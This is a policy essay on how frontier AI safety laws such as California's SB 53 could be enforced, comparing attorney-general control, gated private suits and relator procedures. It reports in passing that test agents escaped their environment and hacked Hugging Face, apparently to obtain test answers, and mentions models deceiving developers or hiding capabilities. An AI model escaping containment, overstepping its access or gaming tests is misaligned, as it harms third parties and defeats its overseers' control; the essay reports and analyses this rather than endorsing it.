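# Between Attorney-General Enforcement and Open Citizen Suits: Shared Enforcement Designs for Frontier AI Laws

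## Who can enforce frontier AI safety laws today

Frontier AI safety laws require the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier developers, to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and to follow it. California passed the first of these laws in September 2025. New York and Illinois now have their own, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. In California and New York, a developer that breaks the law can face a penalty of a million dollars or more, but only if the state's attorney general decides to sue. A watchdog group that finds a developer has not followed its plan can tell the attorney general or a newspaper, but it cannot sue under the statute.

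That rule is an attorney-general monopoly. The open citizen suit is at the other end of the range. It is the broadest form of what lawyers call a private right of action, a statutory permission for private parties to sue over a violation. Nearly anyone may bring an open citizen suit, without proving personal loss or getting an official's permission. In the designs between these two, officials and private parties share enforcement.

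### Duties and penalties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and took in over $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework that says how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send that office summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make misleading statements about any of this.

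SB 53 lets developers decide almost all of what goes into their frameworks. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the law as "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 requires neither, so its effect depends almost entirely on whether developers keep the commitments they write for themselves.

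The enforcement clause of California's SB 53, section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, applies when a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). The state recovers the penalty in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General", so no one else can sue for it. Cities and counties cannot fill the gap with their own rules, because SB 53 overrides local laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

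Amendments in March 2026 brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, close to California's model. Like California's law, it will require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and New York's deadline for reports is 72 hours. The attorney general may sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the Act gives private parties no right to sue over a breach. Nobody can enforce the Act until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

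A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over California's revenue threshold, and a smaller share for today's leading developers, which are far above it. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If a developer promises to rate every new model in four risk categories and then releases three models without any ratings, a court might count three violations or twelve, so the maximum penalty would be $3 million or $12 million. Even $12 million is small beside the revenue from a successful model. The public finding that a developer broke its word on safety is probably the stronger sanction, but it also requires somebody to bring a case.

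The attorney general has exclusive authority only over suits to enforce the statute. Someone injured by a model can still sue under ordinary tort law, and an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger has a separate claim under SB 53.

Congress could still override these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws out of a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. After the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026, Mission Local reported that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. In November 2026 *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), examined the choices California faces as it implements SB 53, which suggests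 that the law was still in force.

### The case for leaving it to the attorney general

The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to moderate Democrats, defended exclusive enforcement in an October 2025 paper, arguing that one public enforcer will apply a law consistently and that nobody will file lawsuits for profit.

Consistency matters more than usual here because the duties are so new. Nobody yet knows how specific a framework must be, or when a departure from it counts as a failure to comply. If hundreds of plaintiffs could bring those questions before dozens of judges, developers might face contradictory answers for years. A single office can choose a clear case first and build from there. But this consistency extends only to one state's statute. Other attorneys general can act against the same company under general consumer law, without needing a frontier AI statute,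 as Florida's did on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names several OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), it accuses them of launching ChatGPT through deceptive practices while disregarding safety warnings.

The worry about profit is a worry about litigation abuse, which takes several forms. One is the weak suit filed to get a settlement. A claim with a one-in-twenty chance of winning $1 million is worth $50,000 on its merits. If defending it through document disclosure and trial would cost $2 million, the defendant saves money by settling for any smaller sum, and the plaintiff's lawyer knows that. Such a payment is called a nuisance settlement. A frontier developer may pay more than most defendants to avoid disclosure, since its documents describe unreleased models and security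 arrangements. However, there are only a handful of these developers, all of them rich and likely to be sued again, so they have good reason to fight the early weak cases to avoid becoming known for settling.

Competitors can also abuse lawsuits, using them to slow a rival's product launch or to see its confidential files. Some rivalries in the field are bitter. For example, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, applied to sue OpenAI in California's name. But rivals are also among the few outsiders who understand the technology well enough to spot a real violation.

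Another problem with letting anyone sue is suits over technicalities. A safety framework can contain dozens of commitments, some about substance and others about headings, dates and formats. If every slip exposes the developer to a penalty that anyone may collect, somebody will look for slips. Worse, developers write their own frameworks, and a company that expects a lawsuit over each sentence will write fewer and vaguer sentences, making the frameworks less informative. Any enforcement creates some of this pressure, but an attorney general with limited time is unlikely to pursue a missing heading.

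### The case against

Limited time is also the first objection to the attorney general's monopoly on enforcement. An attorney general's office handles health care, charities, housing, environmental cases and much else. California's complaint against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, lists eight of the office's lawyers besides the attorney general for one case against one developer. The office will have to let some violations go, and some of those may be serious.

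Attorneys general are also politicians. California elects its attorney general, and several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in the state. Voters can hold an attorney general accountable for protecting a local industry, but this is slow, and few people will base their vote on how SB 53 is enforced. Political pressure can lead to too much enforcement as well as too little, or direct enforcement at the company with the worst press.

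The objection most relevant to the designs between the two extremes is that SB 53 does not require the attorney general to answer a complaint or explain a decision not to sue. An open citizen suit would fully solve this problem, since a plaintiff who got no answer could go to court and get a judge to rule, but it would also remove every protection against the abuses just described. The harm from leaving complaints unanswered is easier to judge from an actual complaint.

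### The Midas Project's complaints

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. At that level, the framework called for safeguards designed to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework about five weeks after SB 53 made frameworks binding.

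Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread its safety framework. The company said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had published with the model, which gave the narrower reading. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release. Nathan Calvin,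 general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the same documents ambiguous.

This is a dispute about what a text means, the kind courts routinely settle. It matters because a developer is hardly bound by its framework if it can announce what the framework means on the day it releases a model. When Nolan asked the California attorney general's office about the matter, a representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed.

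That policy is defensible because it protects companies from the stigma of unproven accusations and keeps suspects from learning what investigators know. But it left the public unable to tell whether the office had judged OpenAI's reading correct, was building a case, had found a violation too small to pursue, or had never opened the letter. Other developers, deciding how closely to follow their own frameworks, had no more information than the Midas Project did.

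In September the group released a new analysis alleging at least three violations that year, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it designated for SB 53. In it, the company committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning tiers to any of them. OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* as an account of how that work lines up with legal requirements.

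For cyber risk, the missing tier is arguably a technicality, because OpenAI did evaluate the models under the Preparedness Framework and gave Astra the framework's highest cyber rating, "critical". The omission is arguably serious for loss of control, a danger that OpenAI's own models had just demonstrated. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk, so there is no substitute for the missing tier. Somebody has to separate the trivial claims from the serious ones, because a rule that barred all technical suits would bar the serious ones too.

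Both complaints also required only public documents. Anyone can check a framework against a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, so outsiders can detect this kind of violation almost as well as the state can.

### California v. OpenAI

The attorney general has been active. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in what it believed was an isolated environment. AI agents running on those models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to get the test answers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models had caused it.

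Officials moved fairly quickly after that. In a multistate letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) faulted OpenAI for never confirming that its isolated environment was actually isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for information, at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, just under four months after OpenAI's admission.

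The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing, assured the public that it kept close watch, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), company spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the state was singling OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta had indeed disclosed break-ins by their own models. That doesn't settle whether the state chose its target unfairly, but a single public enforcer will always be open to the charge.

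The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code provision on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. It does not cite SB 53, and Bonta does not mention SB 53 when he introduces the case. He wants court orders changing OpenAI's conduct, restitution, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Those penalties come from the Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53.

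SB 53 could still play a part. The word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law allows a plaintiff to sue under it over violations of other statutes, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the central duty in SB 53. But he relies mainly on the older laws, probably because the state had already weakened part of an SB 53 case. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the Act.

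The choice lowers the penalty for each violation. At $2,500 each, 400 violations equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. If a court counted each of the little over 80 loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI has admitted to the state as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total roughly $400,000. They would be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled, as California courts have sometimes done in deception cases. The court orders and the surrender of profits matter more than the penalties.

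The suit offers evidence both for and against the attorney general's monopoly on enforcement. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, Xinhua reports, but it gave Bonta's office a figure of 80. No watchdog group could have forced OpenAI to disclose that figure, because private plaintiffs cannot issue subpoenas until they have a lawsuit under way. Yet Bonta's subpoenas produced little else. He accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him describing the material it provided as publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

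It also took an extraordinary event to get this far. The victim detected and announced the attack, newspapers around the world covered it, and attorneys general in other states were already writing letters. There is no such pressure when a developer quietly skips a step in its framework.

### What the state keeps confidential

Outsiders cannot read most of what developers tell the state, which limits how closely they can watch developers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' legislative database (*SB 53*, 2025), the Act exempts three kinds of document from California's public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of the risks from internal use of models, and reports from employees who believe that their company is breaking the law or endangering the public. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public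 safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they remove.

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will issue a yearly report of anonymised and combined incident details. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, among other things. There are so few large developers that even an anonymous entry could identify its subject, so the office may publish very little.

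The exemptions keep these reports confidential because an incident report may describe a weakness that the developer has yet to fix, and an employee who feared publicity might never submit a report. But the exemptions also prevent the public from learning whether a developer has filed a report the law required, or whether that report was accurate.

Many incidents never reach the state. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that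 the Hugging Face attack satisfied every element. Even when an incident is reportable, the report requires little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI itself has since asked California to strengthen its law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

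An earlier version of SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, who enforces the law. From 2030, it would also have required yearly independent audits of whether each developer followed its plan, with a summary for the attorney general. The final version dropped the audits and routed the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot sue. Members of the public may also send reports to the office, but it is required to review only those from developers.

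Voluntary openness has not filled the gap. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they published valuable findings. But Mission Local reports that the company confined them to an 18-day window, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Outsiders can therefore catch a developer whose published documents contradict each other, as the Midas Project says it did, but they can't detect a rating for a test that was never run if it is consistent with the developer's other documents. That would only come to light if an employee talked or an attorney general already had a reason to ask.

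## The choices that distinguish one design from another

A legislature that wants more than one enforcer for a frontier AI law has to decide who may start a case, who controls it afterwards, who collects the money, what a court may order, and what happens if the attorney general does nothing.

Legislatures can combine these choices fairly freely. A law could let a watchdog group sue but allow the attorney general to take over the case. It could let the group keep control of the case but limit the court to ordering compliance, without damages or penalties (an injunction-only suit). Or it could allow only the state to sue, while paying insiders for information.

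One easily overlooked choice is whether a private party may sue when officials do not act. When the attorney general's office would not say what it was doing about the Midas Project's first complaint, the group had no way to enforce SB 53 in court itself. If the law had allowed this, the group could have sued once a deadline passed.

### Three complaints about private suits

The legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom reduces the case against private enforcement to three complaints in *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* (2013): private plaintiffs are too zealous, they coordinate badly, and they pull the law away from what the legislature meant. He finds some truth in all three. He thinks the complaint about zeal is overblown in its strongest form, the usual complaint about coordination overlooks several problems, and the complaint about legislative intent remains a substantial concern despite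 the objections to it.

Critics call private plaintiffs overzealous because their incentives differ from a public enforcer's. A public enforcer can drop a case that would do society more harm than good, while a private plaintiff will sue whenever the expected payoff exceeds the plaintiff's own costs. But Engstrom points out that private enforcement is sometimes much cheaper, especially when insiders know about misconduct that an agency could hardly discover. Private plaintiffs can also be too timid. A lawyer may avoid a strong case against a company that can afford to fight for years, as every large frontier developer can.

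Poor coordination can lead to several plaintiffs suing over one violation, or to a suit that wrecks a regulator's negotiations with a company. It can also produce bad precedents, because a company that expects many suits can settle the ones it would lose and fight the ones it would win, so that courts rule mostly on weak cases. This matters a good deal for a law as new as SB 53. If an ill-prepared plaintiff brought and lost the first case about what counts as complying with a safety framework, the ruling might limit the attorney general in later cases.

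The third complaint is that private enforcement drifts from the legislature's purpose, because lawyers can profit by using gaps in a statute to extend its reach. Courts or legislators may eventually correct them, but defendants pay in the meantime. Engstrom gives the example of securities law, where plaintiffs tried to extend liability to companies that had helped others commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the theory in 2008, after several defendants had agreed to settlements worth billions. But a legislature may choose private enforcement because it expects a future executive to neglect the law.

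### How payment changes enforcement

Economists have studied a purer version of the problem, in which the state pays private enforcers out of the fines they win. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed letting private firms investigate and prosecute offences. A firm would keep the whole fine if it won and pay the defendant's legal costs if it lost. A salaried official might accept a bribe smaller than the fine, but a firm that keeps the whole fine has little reason to.

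Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that this would produce too much enforcement. Suppose an offence does $10,000 of harm. The state can catch every offender and fine each one $10,000, or catch one in ten and fine each of those $100,000. The expected fine is the same, but catching one in ten takes far less detective work. If private enforcers collected the fines, the $100,000 reward would attract more investigators, who would catch more than one in ten and so do the extra detective work the state had avoided.

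Landes and Posner pointed out that letting enforcers keep only part of the fine invites side deals. If the fine is $1 million and the enforcer keeps a quarter, the enforcer and the defendant both gain from any private payment between $250,000 and $1 million. Engstrom adds that when the enforcer sues on the government's behalf, the defendant may pay extra for a broad release that stops the government from bringing related claims later.

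Landes and Posner also defended officials' power not to enforce. Legislatures write rules too broadly because they cannot foresee every case, and officials correct for this by ignoring harmless violations, as police do with minor traffic offences. A profit-seeking enforcer sues over any violation that pays, which for frontier AI would include missing headings and late updates in a safety framework.

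However, they did not expect overspending on detection where everyone already knows who broke the rule, as in most contract disputes. A complaint that compares a developer's framework with its system card is close to that situation. When the violator is known, they feared a rush to claim the reward. If the first person to file owned the claim, people would file bare accusations against large companies and wait for competent lawyers to buy them out.

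Polinsky's *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1979) showed that private enforcement can also be insufficient, particularly when the harm is large. A private enforcer has to cover its costs from fines. If an offence is harmful enough, society wants to deter almost everyone from it, but that leaves few offenders to fine. A government, unlike a firm, can keep enforcing the law at a loss. In one of Polinsky's numerical examples, public enforcement was the best choice for sufficiently harmful offences even though it cost twice as much as enforcement by a private monopoly.

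Raising the bounty helps only sometimes. Polinsky found that when many private enforcers compete, a bounty of the right size brings enforcement to the ideal level or very close to it. A single private enforcer would hold back however large the bounty, because it knows that deterring everyone would end its income. In his example, even an enormous bounty would not get it to catch more than half of offenders.

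If SB 53 paid private enforcers a share of the penalties, they might bring too many suits over violations visible in public documents, which cost little to find. They could also bring too few suits over hidden failures, such as a safety test that nobody ran, which are expensive to find. The penalty is capped at $1 million even if the failure risks a billion dollars in damage, and there are only a few developers to sue, so nobody could make a living from looking for such failures.

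### A model of the decision to sue

Engstrom describes the standard economic model of the decision to sue as a comparison of a suit's expected value with its cost. Adding an official gate gives a simple rule. A lawyer files if

*g* × max(*n*, *pB* − *t*) − *c* > 0

Here *g* is the chance that the suit gets through the gate, *n* is the nuisance settlement, *p* is the chance of winning, *B* is what the winner collects, *t* is the cost of trial and *c* is the cost of filing. The "max" means that a lawyer whose suit gets through either settles or goes to trial, whichever is worth more.

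A weak suit might have a 5% chance of winning $1 million. Filing costs the lawyer $50,000, a trial would cost another $200,000, and the defendant would pay $200,000 to avoid one. Once the suit is filed, going to trial would lose the lawyer $150,000 on average (0.05 × $1 million, minus $200,000), so the lawyer settles and gains $150,000 after the filing cost. A strong suit with the same costs but a 60% chance of winning is worth taking to trial, where the expected gain after all costs is $350,000.

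The table shows how several rules change the expected gain. The numbers are invented, and the licence is assumed to pass 10% of weak suits and 80% of strong ones.

| Rule | Weak suit | Strong suit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Open gate, winner collects $1 million | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| Official licence, winner collects $1 million | −$30,000 | $270,000 |
| No private settlements, winner collects $1 million | −$50,000 | $350,000 |
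| Open gate, winner collects $300,000 in fees | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Official licence, winner collects $300,000 in fees | −$30,000 | $110,000 |
| No private settlements, winner collects $300,000 in fees | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |

In this model, cutting the winner's pay, the usual answer to abusive litigation, has no effect on the weak suit because its value never depended on winning. But with only $300,000 in fees at stake, the lawyer with the strong suit would lose $20,000 on average by going to trial. That lawyer therefore takes the same $200,000 settlement as the lawyer with the weak case, and no court decides whether the developer broke its promise.

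Banning private settlements stops the weak suit from being filed, but if the pay for winning is also low, it stops the strong suit too. The lawyer in the strong case spends $250,000 on filing and trial and wins 60% of the time, so a win has to pay about $417,000 for the lawyer to break even. Fee shifting, the rule that a losing defendant pays the winner's lawyers, won't support such suits if it only repays the costs of the cases that succeed. Higher fees or donations to a nonprofit have to cover the costs of the cases that fail.

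A licence works whether the winner collects $1 million or $300,000, provided the official can tell strong suits from weak ones. At $1 million, even a lottery that admits one suit in five would deter the weak suit and leave the strong one barely worth filing, but it would reject four-fifths of the strong suits. At $300,000, the lottery would deter both.

The model's lawyer cares only about money, but a competitor might sue to delay a product and a watchdog group might sue to establish a principle. The nuisance settlement is also fixed in the model, though a developer that expects more suits may refuse to pay, especially if it realises that the lawyer would lose money at trial. The model omits collusive settlements and the delay and expense of the gate itself. It also includes only the lawyer's gain, so a suit over a dangerous omission counts the same as an equally winnable suit over a heading.

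### Five ways to build a gate

Engstrom calls an official with influence over private suits a gatekeeper, and he describes the possible powers along five dimensions.

**Affirmative or residual powers.** An affirmative power comes from a statute that lets the official control or end private suits. Without such a statute, an agency still has residual powers under ordinary court rules. It can ask to join a case or file a brief giving its opinion, but it has to persuade the judge like anyone else.

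**A gatekeeper can screen suits case by case or wholesale.** More than thirty American states have at some point used panels to screen medical malpractice claims one at a time. A wholesale gatekeeper allows or bars whole categories of suit, as the Food and Drug Administration tries to do when it issues rules meant to displace state injury law. For frontier AI, a wholesale rule might allow private suits over missing risk assessments but never over formatting, or suspend all private suits until the state explains what compliance requires.

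**A public agency's view of a private claim can be advisory or binding.** Workers must take most federal job discrimination claims to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission before they can sue. The commission investigates some of them and may say whether it finds reasonable cause, but its view is advisory because it cannot refuse the letter that permits a lawsuit. By contrast, under the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue over fraud against the federal government, the Justice Department can have a suit dismissed.

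**Passive gate or active displacement.** With a passive gate, an official can block a private suit just by announcing a decision, while active displacement requires the official to do the enforcing. Under most federal pollution laws, the Environmental Protection Agency can block a private suit only by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently. Blocking a suit this way takes more work, although officials can bring a sham case. In one water pollution case, a lower court found that the defendant and a state agency had arranged a collusive lawsuit and settlement to keep private plaintiffs out.

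**Veto or licence.** Under a veto design, a private suit may proceed unless an official takes it over or has it dismissed. Under a licence design, it needs an official's permission to proceed. California has a licence procedure, which Musk used when he applied to sue OpenAI in the state's name, although Engstrom knew of no such regime in operation.

A law can combine these features, but a licence is much closer than a veto to the attorney general's present monopoly on enforcement. If the attorney general ignores every request for a licence, nobody else can sue, as is the case now.

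### Doubts about the gatekeepers

All this assumes that officials will use their powers well. Engstrom has doubts about their capacity, their independence from the companies they regulate, and their political incentives.

On capacity, he thinks agencies are better placed than courts to decide which categories of suit are useful, but perhaps no better at judging whether a particular suit will succeed. One study he discusses covered 1,600 job discrimination suits filed between 1988 and 2003, and found that the employment commission's assessments were poor predictors of how the suits turned out. The study could not test the many claims that never reached court. The Justice Department did show some ability to identify successful suits under the False Claims Act, but it has an unusual advantage because the alleged victim is another part of the government, which can hand over its records.

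A state attorney general would have no such access to a frontier developer's files, though subpoenas would help. The office might be more useful in judging which violations matter. For each missing risk tier in the Midas Project's September complaint, a court would decide only whether OpenAI had broken its commitment. An attorney general acting as gatekeeper could allow the claim about loss of control and refuse the more technical one about cyber offence.

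Engstrom's second doubt concerns capture, the tendency of regulators to serve the industries they oversee. He found that the Justice Department was less likely to join fraud suits against Fortune 100 companies and leading defence contractors, and more likely to join suits in which its former lawyers represented the plaintiff. Neither pattern proves favouritism. Large companies may attract weaker suits, for example, because plaintiffs expect them to pay.

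He expects capture to be worse when officials decide case by case, because the public rarely notices a single decision. In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mark Seidenfeld reads him as strongly favouring wholesale rules where the costs of private suits don't depend on the facts of each case. That condition probably fails for safety frameworks, because each developer writes its own and the same omission can be trivial in one and dangerous in another.

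Political incentives may distort decisions even if nobody has captured the office. An official gets credit for joining a case and winning it, but none for quietly ending a bad one. Ending a suit is also risky, since the accusation may turn out to be true. Engstrom reported that, as of 2013, the Justice Department rarely used its power to dismiss fraud suits. A cautious attorney general with a veto might likewise let weak suits through. If suits instead need the attorney general's licence, the easy course is to leave requests unanswered, which blocks strong suits as well as weak ones.

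Legislatures can counter this inertia. Engstrom discusses one proposal that would make the agency pay a winning defendant's legal costs in any suit the agency had declined to join, so that ignoring a bad case could cost it money. Legislatures could also require the agency to give written reasons for each decision, but Engstrom is wary of this because publicity may encourage officials to chase visible victories and expose them to more pressure from legislators.

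## Suits that need the attorney general's permission

In 2013, Engstrom knew of no licence regime in operation, but English law has had one since at least the nineteenth century, and California has two. One of the California regimes covers disputes over who may hold public office. The other covers charitable assets, and Musk tried to use it against OpenAI.

### The English relator action

English law traditionally did not let people sue to stop a public wrong unless it also affected their own rights. Only the attorney general could sue on the public's behalf. But a private party could sue in the attorney general's name with his permission, and was then called the relator. Relators could have plenty to gain from these suits. In the High Court judgment *Matthew Campbell, R (on the application of) v His Majesty's Attorney General*, Chamberlain and Stuart-Smith (2025) describe a 1902 case in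 which bus operators had used the procedure to stop London County Council from running its own buses.

The leading case on refusals, *Gouriet v Union of Post Office Workers*, began in January 1977, when the union's executive called for a one-week ban on mail to and from South Africa. Interfering with the mail was a crime. John Gouriet, secretary of the National Association for Freedom, a campaign group, asked the attorney general, Samuel Silkin, for permission to seek an injunction. Silkin refused without giving reasons, according to *The Relator Injunction*, a commentary on the case. He told Parliament in a written answer that this was the only time he had refused an individual permission to seek an injunction against a crime (Hansard (1977)). Gouriet then sued in his own name.

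He lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in a decision reported in 1978. By then he had stopped arguing that judges could review the refusal, so the only question was whether he could sue without permission. The Lords ruled that he could not, partly because hearing him would have meant overruling Silkin indirectly. Lord Wilberforce wrote that the attorney general's exclusive right to represent the public was "not technical, not procedural, not fictional" but constitutional. Lord Fraser added that if an attorney general made a serious mistake in withholding consent, the remedy was political, through Parliament. Silkin did have to defend his refusal in the Commons, and Hansard (1977) records that one member called out "Resign" before Silkin had said a word.

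The rule that courts cannot review the attorney general's refusals survives. In 2025 Chamberlain and Stuart-Smith considered whether Matthew Campbell, whose brother died in the World Trade Center, could challenge a refusal of permission to seek a new inquest. They saw little reason to exempt the attorney general's refusals from review when courts can, in exceptional cases, review the decisions of the chief public prosecutor. But they held that precedent bound every court below the Supreme Court, "however anomalous this may seem". Legal pressure still had some effect. The attorney general's office had withdrawn an earlier refusal 11 days after Campbell's barrister sent it a draft of his challenge, but it refused him again a few months later.

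### California's quo warranto procedure

Quo warranto, Latin for "by what authority", began as a way for English kings to challenge subjects who claimed offices or privileges from the crown. In California, people now use it mainly to challenge someone's right to hold public office, for example because a council member lives outside the district. It doesn't cover misconduct in office, and nobody could use it against a developer that broke its safety framework. But its procedure is a ready model for a frontier AI law that lets people sue with the attorney general's permission.

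An applicant's lawyer prepares a sworn statement of facts, a legal argument and the complaint the applicant wants to file, and sends them to the proposed defendant and the attorney general. The defendant has 15 to 20 days to respond, and the applicant then has 10 days to reply, according to *Quo Warranto*, a guide for applicants from the California Attorney General's Office. Neither side can demand documents from the other at this stage, though the office may ask either for more information.

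An older set of guidelines from the California Attorney General's Office, *Quo Warranto* (1990), required detailed facts supported by direct evidence. California's Supreme Court had upheld a demand for facts so specific that an applicant could face perjury charges if they were false. In a frontier AI case, a watchdog could easily meet this standard if its claim rested on comparing a developer's published documents. But if it suspected that the developer had never run a safety test, it would need an employee to come forward, because it couldn't demand the test records until it had permission to sue.

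The office then grants permission only if quo warranto is an available remedy for this kind of dispute, the application raises a substantial issue of law or fact, and it would serve the public interest for a court to resolve that issue. The office does not try to decide who is right, a task Engstrom doubted agencies could do well. The 1990 guidelines were less consistent about this. They disclaimed any prediction of who would win but also required a strong initial case, because these suits disrupt local government.

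An applicant who is refused has little recourse. California judges, unlike English ones, can in theory order the attorney general to grant permission, but only if the refusal was "extreme and clearly indefensible". As of 1990, no California judge had done so.

A successful applicant sues as a relator in the name of the People of the State of California. Before filing, the relator must normally post a $500 bond to protect the state against costs. The attorney general can require changes to the complaint, take over the case, end it over the relator's objection or forbid an appeal, so a California licence also leaves the attorney general with most of the powers of a veto design. A defendant who loses must leave office and pay costs, and the court may add a fine of up to $5,000. The fine goes to the state treasury, so relators cannot profit from it.

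### A refusal and a grant

In *Opinion No. 23-901*, Bonta and Lee (2024) refused to let a nonprofit called Government Watchdogs sue to remove Pablo Bryant from the board of a resource conservation district in Riverside County. The nonprofit complained that Bryant had applied for reappointment two months before the application period opened and corrected a landowner's address on the form seven weeks after the period closed. Bonta and Lee called these "minor irregularities at worst". No law made the opening date binding, and Bryant had been eligible throughout. Since they saw no substantial issue for a court to decide, they found no public interest in a suit. A complaint about a missing heading in a safety framework would probably fail for the same reason.

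An application from the city of Avenal was much stronger. In an April 2026 recall election, more than three-quarters of voters chose to remove four of the city's five council members. The four kept attending meetings and approving spending, and on 11 June three of them passed a resolution declaring the recall illegitimate. Supporters of the recall applied for permission to sue that day, and *Opinion No. 26-601* (Bonta and Welindt, 2026) granted it on 17 June.

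The council members had objected that two of them would finish their terms in November anyway, and that removing all four would leave the council unable to function. Bonta and Welindt answered that allowing officials to disregard an election would not serve the public interest. They left the practical problems for the court to consider when choosing a remedy.

### How often applicants succeed, and how long they wait

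Between January 2023 and 20 November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office published decisions on 21 quo warranto applications, granting 17 and refusing four. The count for 2023 to 2025 comes from Ezel's *California Attorney General Opinions* (2026), a list of short summaries, and the count for 2026 comes from the office's own lists, *Opinions published in 2026* (2026) and *Legal Opinions of the Attorney General*. The true success rate may be lower than 17 in 21, because the office has long issued some decisions only as letters and may be less likely to publish a routine refusal.

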